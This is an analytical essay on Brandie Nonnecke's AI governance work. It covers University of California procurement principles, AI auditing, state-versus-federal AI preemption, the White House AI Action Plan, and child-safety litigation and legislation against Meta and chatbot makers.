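A large customer can set its own conditions for AI without waiting for legislation. The University of California began working on such conditions in 2020, when its president, Michael Drake, and his predecessor, Janet Napolitano, launched a working group on AI. Nonnecke led the group with Stuart Russell and Alexander Bustamante, the university's chief compliance officer. Galindo's *UC Adopts Recommendations for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists the four high-risk areas the group examined: health, human resources, policing and student experience.

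The web version of the final report, University of California's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), acknowledges Nonnecke and two research assistants for leading its writing and design, so it is somewhat better evidence of her views than most committee reports. Drake adopted its principles and recommendations in October 2021. The university was to build the principles into purchasing, set up campus councils, and assess the risks of AI tools before buying them and throughout their use. A permanent AI Council, which Nonnecke also co-chaired, took on this work. Its tasks include training and guidance on recording AI tools in a public database, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC AI Council*.

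The first of the eight principles is "appropriateness". In a June 2025 interview with Publishers Weekly, Nonnecke explained it as asking whether a task needs AI, or whether the process is "clunky and outdated" and should change instead. For example, if a campus takes six weeks to reimburse travel because each claim needs four signatures, it could require one signature instead of buying software to collect all four. NIST's framework also mentions alternatives to AI, but a buyer is more likely to take them seriously than a developer with a product to sell.

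Nonnecke told Publishers Weekly that all ten campuses had bargained together, which let them tell vendors "these are our conditions". She advised small libraries to bargain together too, and to buy only from vendors that are open about their products. She thought vendors probably needed libraries more than libraries needed them.

The strategy makes sense, because a vendor that refuses the university's terms risks losing ten campuses at once. But Nonnecke didn't name a condition that a vendor had accepted or a product that the university had turned down, so the interview is weak evidence that the strategy works. A group of libraries also has much more leverage over a company that sells catalog software than over Google. And purchasing terms mostly protect the people the buyer serves, because the same vendor can sell a worse version to a customer that asks for less.

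Nonnecke has described the university as the first to adopt such principles. McMillan, in the university's own announcement, called it "one of the first", which is the safer claim.

### Auditors without standards

Few libraries can test a model themselves, so a buyer may want to hire an outside expert. In the same interview, Nonnecke warned that a new industry of AI auditors, certifiers and licensors had no agreed standards for what an audit or a certificate should involve. One auditor might read a vendor's documents while another runs 10,000 fictional résumés through the vendor's software. Both can call their work an audit, and buyers may not know which kind they got.

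The lack of agreed standards is also a problem for the profile, which recommends independent auditing as one way to reduce risk. Barrett and colleagues quote a warning that shallow audits can provide "a sense of false assurance", but a company can choose a shallow audit and still say that it followed the recommendation.

Little had changed by October 2026 in at least one industry, finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the industry had no shared framework for validating AI agents, so customers, boards and examiners depended on what each institution said about its own system. Federal banking agencies had issued new guidance on model risk that April, but it excluded generative AI and agents. Finance has unusually mature risk management, so other industries may well be further behind.

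Nonnecke also asked who is responsible when a tool causes harm, but she didn't propose an answer. Suppose a library's chatbot gives a visitor the wrong deadline for appealing a benefits decision, and she loses the benefit. The library chose the chatbot, a vendor built it, another company trained the model, and an auditor approved it. Contracts can settle which of them reimburses the others, but the visitor signed none. Under the profile, each organization should take on the risk management tasks for which it has the best information or ability. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but it doesn't settle whom a court should order to pay.

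### Small firms and investors

In a 2024 interview with TechCrunch, Nonnecke called the claim that "regulation stifles innovation" overused and often untrue. Nonnecke argued that smaller firms can have a "late-mover advantage" because they can learn from the larger companies that developed responsible practices first, and from the guidance that academics, civil society and governments have published since.

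The profile gives this some support. It is free, and its authors expect the costs to be minimal for companies that build products on someone else's model, because the most expensive steps fall on the model's developer. A startup making a tutoring app can take a list of likely misuses from the profile, but not an audit of its own app. A large company can also spread such costs over millions of users, and a company that launches later may find that those users already have a product they like. Nonnecke gave no examples or figures, and "often untrue" is compatible with regulation sometimes holding companies back.

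Nonnecke also wanted investors to make responsible practices a critical factor in what they fund. Investors have influence early, when changing a product is cheap. But they want returns, and if a fund insists on six more months of testing, a rival fund's startup may take the market. Investors would have a stronger reason to insist if careless companies faced the penalties the policy brief proposed.

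### Present uses and catastrophic risks

Nonnecke told TechCrunch that one of the most pressing issues in AI was to avoid getting "hung up on the latest hype cycles". Generative AI mattered, Nonnecke said, but other kinds of machine learning were already being used to make decisions, often unnoticed, that affected people's ability to exercise their rights. Nonnecke thought it more important to look at how and where machine learning is applied, "regardless of its technological prowess".

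*Beyond the Hype* (Nonnecke, 2024), a presentation posted on a California State Assembly committee's website, has a similar emphasis. It uses apples and tomatoes to explain how software learns to classify things and how it makes mistakes. In the speaker's notes, Nonnecke warns that a poor understanding of technology can lead to "knee-jerk reactions, fear and an impulse to regulate". So Nonnecke, though impatient with the slogan about innovation, did not welcome every new rule.

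This emphasis is slightly at odds with the co-authored work, since the profile is about the most capable models and covers biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Barrett and colleagues partly reconciled the two in the 2022 paper, arguing that harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe and that catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most. Ranking job applicants is a present use of AI, but it is also a large-scale risk if a thousand employers use software built on one biased model, because the same person may be turned down by all of them.

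The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where the danger depends on the technological prowess that Nonnecke wanted people to look past. The two positions are compatible, but they point to different priorities. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, would have to divide them between the hiring software company and the frontier lab. Nonnecke repeatedly signed work on catastrophic risk, so that interest can't be attributed only to co-authors. Still, the interview better reflects Nonnecke's own emphasis in 2024, which was on systems already in use.

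The distinction has become harder to draw since then. As *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out, an agent's risks change when its developer updates the underlying model. A bank that uses an agent therefore has to keep track of the latest models to understand its own system.

In 2025 Nonnecke was also among the first reviewers of a state working group's draft report on frontier AI, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report*. The draft covered evidence-based policymaking, the balance between transparency and security, and how much regulation is appropriate. The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025), that June. CITRIS's notice doesn't include Nonnecke's opinion of the draft, and reviewing it doesn't mean she endorsed the report's conclusions.

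## 2025 to 2026: state laws, federal policy and children's safety

Around the time Nonnecke joined ARI in 2025, Congress was considering a ban on most state AI laws. The House passed the ban in May as part of a budget bill. As Bullock explained in *AI Federalism* (2025), it would have kept states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, without offering federal rules to replace them. Supporters of the ban said that state rules would hold back innovation. On June 20, before the Senate had voted, ARI published a short statistical analysis by Nonnecke that suggested otherwise.

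### Do state laws make people use AI more?

Nonnecke (2025), in *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, compared the number of AI laws in effect in each state with how often people there searched Google for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Nonnecke took the law counts from a tracker that the law firm Orrick maintains, and used searches as a proxy for AI use because AI companies don't publish user numbers by state. Google Trends scores each state from 0 to 100 by the share of its searches that go to a topic, so large states don't score high just because they are large.

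People in states with more AI laws tended to search more for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that the number of laws statistically accounts for about 18% of the variation between states for ChatGPT, 21% for Gemini and 20% for Claude.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 50 states and no real relationship, a correlation of 0.42 or stronger would occur only about twice in a thousand tries. But the three results aren't independent, because they all use the same law counts, and people who are curious about one chatbot are probably curious about the others.

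The bigger problem is that the analysis can't show what caused the correlation. It reports no controls for income, education or technology employment, and a state with many graduates and software companies may well have both more searches and more AI bills. Suppose the share of graduates had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of laws and also with searches. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, between laws and searches, even if the laws had no effect. Causation could also run the other way, if legislators write AI laws because their constituents already use AI. Nonnecke mentioned digital infrastructure and active tech sectors as possible explanations but still concluded that state laws do not hinder public interest and may help drive it, and the data can't support either claim.

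The law counts are also a crude measure of regulation. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. For example, 22 states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. A count gives such a ban the same weight as Colorado's AI Act, which placed extensive duties on developers. Nonnecke cited Colorado as an example of a state with many laws and high interest, but that act had not yet taken effect.

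A better study would follow similar states before and after one of them passed a law. Even then, searches would be a poor measure of developers' costs, because a company might spend millions on lawyers or delay a product while people in every state kept looking up ChatGPT. The analysis does offer a weak reason to doubt that state laws had discouraged people from using chatbots.

### The White House plan

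Within two weeks of Nonnecke's analysis, the Senate removed the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which revived the idea in a milder form. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke approved of most of the plan and thought many of its provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus.

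Nonnecke supported federal investment in interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and Nonnecke considered that a serious national security risk if the government uses such models in defense or intelligence. Nonnecke also welcomed federal tests of whether models could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon, and checks for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Nonnecke backed stricter export enforcement to stop the black-market sale of advanced chips to China.

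The article compares the plan's evaluations to the approvals of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This overstates the plan's evaluations, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market until the manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective, whereas the evaluations in the article consist of test facilities, guidelines and coordination between agencies. In 2023 Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman had asked lawmakers to require testing and to penalize companies that broke the rules, but the article includes neither request.

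Nonnecke had three main concerns. The first was that the plan cracked down on smuggling while promoting exports of other American technology, which could include Nvidia's H20 chip. The H20 is excellent for running trained models. China might then use advanced AI more widely even if it still struggled to train its own.

The second was that the plan would let the White House budget office limit AI-related funding to states according to their AI rules, so a state could lose funds for requiring transparency or protecting civil rights. Nonnecke warned that this could set a dangerous precedent. Events supported her warning in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

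The third was procurement. Federal agencies would buy large language models only from developers who could show their systems were "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias". Nonnecke thought the required disclosures could help the public understand and trust AI, but feared that officials would use these vague terms to exclude companies or suppress legitimate ethical safeguards. The fear is reasonable, though the University of California's principles, which Nonnecke helped write, also use broad terms. Encouraging large buyers to set conditions is likely to lead some to set bad ones.

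### One rule or fifty

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but by early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

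Trump's executive order followed on December 11. Besides the funding condition, it directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

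In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, but no judge had ruled yet. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the act since signing it.

The best argument for a single national rule concerns how companies train models. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, made this argument to a House subcommittee by comparing AI models with pork. California bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, but farmers elsewhere can still sell such pork in other states. An AI lab can't afford 50 training runs that each last months, so a state that changes how a lab trains a model changes it for everyone. People in Ohio may then wait longer for a product, or never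 get it, because of legislators they can't vote out. Frazier also argued that dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons are national problems. States would keep their power over how people use AI within their borders.

Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development. But in September 2025 they found that state laws had not produced the chaotic conflicts people feared. Most laws covered particular uses of AI, and the bills on the most advanced models mainly concerned transparency. A company can often satisfy several transparency laws with one thorough report and doesn't have to retrain its models. Frazier's argument is much stronger against a law that dictates how models are trained or blocks a release, as a New York bill would have done for models posing "unreasonable" risks.

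They also found that when Congress displaced state rules, it usually supplied federal ones. In the late 1980s, for example, food companies worried about conflicting state rules for nutrition labels. Congress wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. Bullock similarly concluded from the history of airlines and electricity that Congress should preempt only as much state law as its own policy covers, and adjust the boundary as the technology develops.

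The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that advice. According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and report serious incidents. The largest would also need a federally licensed verifier with access to their internal records. As introduced, the bill limits state rules for developers only on those subjects and mainly targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

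On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, so this version has some momentum there. But companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so they have less reason to support the bill. Someone would also have to decide what counts as more protective. For example, if a state made developers publish security flaws that federal law kept confidential, both the public and hackers would learn about them.

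ARI clearly sided against preemption in November 2025, when it publicized a letter in which more than 290 state lawmakers opposed adding it to the defense bill, as MacKenzie reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Nonnecke's signed pieces from that summer are more guarded. The adoption analysis defends "thoughtful governance", and the article on the Action Plan objects to using federal money to punish states. Neither takes a position on whether a federal AI law should let states set stricter rules.

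According to NISO's account of her February 2026 keynote, "AI without the Sci-Fi", Nonnecke explained the types of machine learning and reminded the audience that AI isn't magic, but did not discuss the dispute.

### The verdicts against Meta

Nonnecke asked more directly for a federal law after juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in 2026. She and Allie Maloney, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described the two cases in ARI's *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising, but not enough*. New Mexico's attorney general had sued over the sexual exploitation of minors. The jury found that Meta knew about the abuse on its platforms, failed to design sufficient safeguards, and so violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. In California, a private lawsuit alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep minors on them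 for harmful lengths of time. The jury found that Meta was negligent and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm.

Nonnecke and Maloney saw a fundamental shift from disputes over content to disputes over product design. For example, if autoplay keeps a 13-year-old watching videos until three in the morning, a lawyer can argue that the feature harmed the child whatever the videos showed. But if the complaint is that one video encouraged self-harm, the platform can answer that a user made it and invoke Section 230, which had already defeated California's AB 2655.

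Recommendation systems are harder to classify because they are part of the design but choose videos partly for their content. Nonnecke and Maloney acknowledged that courts remain divided and that some treat recommendations as protected editorial decisions.

Families have sued OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, alleging that chatbots harmed minors, and defendants have argued that Section 230 protects output generated from a user's prompt. That argument looks weak when the model writes the harmful passage, since no user posted it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court let claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death proceed, but it did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

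### Why verdicts might not be enough

Nonnecke and Maloney gave several reasons not to rely on the courts. Lawsuits come after the harm and often take years. An appeals court can overturn a verdict, and another judge may treat the same feature as protected speech. Carmakers and toy companies have to meet national safety standards, but platforms don't, and no law requires them to test for foreseeable harm to minors before release. Nonnecke and Maloney therefore asked Congress for a duty of care that covers both platforms and AI developers.

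This is a good argument for a clear rule, but a duty of care solves only part of the problem. Unless the law also requires testing, a company can still release a product, wait for a complaint and argue that it acted reasonably. Courts would then have to decide what "reasonable" means for a feature they have never seen. The main benefit is that a regulator, if Congress gave it the power, could act on a dangerous design without waiting for an injured family to sue.

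A settlement in August 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. Meta agreed with 47 states to pay up to $17.1 billion over claims that it had designed its platforms to addict minors, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *After Meta's Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online* (2026). It also accepted a default two-hour limit for minors, fewer notifications during school hours, and a way for teenagers to turn off autoplay. Litigation therefore changed a product's design on a large scale, but the safeguards bind only Meta and last for 10 years. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), used the settlement's limited reach and duration to argue for the bill.

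KOSA would impose a duty of care on social media platforms, but the two chambers disagree about that duty. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for a child-safety package without one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate's version of KOSA, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. It was one of four bills the committee advanced that day to protect children from addictive features and AI chatbots, and several senators had already called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. At the end of August, Blackburn still hoped for a full Senate vote. The chambers then had until this Congress ends in early January to agree on a text, or they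 would have to start again.

### Speech, privacy and the price of a federal duty

Blackburn told The Daily Signal that some House members objected that a duty of care would infringe free speech. For example, a platform that may be liable for foreseeable eating disorders would be safest hiding every discussion of them from teenagers, including a forum where patients help one another recover. Supporters can answer that the duty concerns design, and that a limit on autoplay or late-night notifications applies to every kind of speech. That answer works well for those features but less well for recommendations, because a platform can't stop promoting starvation diets to a 14-year-old without judging what the posts say.

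Privacy is a problem because a platform can't treat minors differently unless it knows which users are minors. Blackburn's broader AI proposal would require age verification for all chatbot users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A 45-year-old asking about depression might have to upload an ID first, and hackers could steal it if the company stores it. The White House's framework favors methods such as a parent's statement of a child's age, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. These methods reveal less about users, but children can get around them more easily. Nonnecke and Maloney's article mentions the First Amendment only as a defense that platforms raise and doesn't discuss age verification, a surprising gap for an article co-written by a former member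 of California's privacy agency board.

The article cites Blackburn's proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as a possible way to enact the duty. Blackburn released it as a discussion draft in March 2026. It includes the Senate's version of KOSA and a duty of care for chatbot developers, and it would repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal goes well beyond what Nonnecke and Maloney asked for, because it would expose platforms to lawsuits over their design and over users' posts.

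The draft would also preempt some state laws. Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises "one federal rulebook", and Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) lists preemption among the draft's effects. But Barnes & Thornburg found that the text leaves states much more room than that phrase suggests. Certain provisions would override conflicting state laws, and the section on digital replicas would displace many state claims. But a general clause preserves broadly applicable state law, and the titles on minors' safety and AI companions expressly let states offer greater protection. KOSA's duty of care would therefore be a minimum that states could exceed. The separate duty for chatbot developers is in another title, where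 states might have to rely on the general clause.

Nonnecke and Maloney didn't discuss any of this, so their article doesn't show how much state authority either of them would give up for a federal duty of care. The Senate negotiators' draft raised that question in September. ARI warned against a bad bargain in a letter that month, but in the article Nonnecke had said only that Congress should act.
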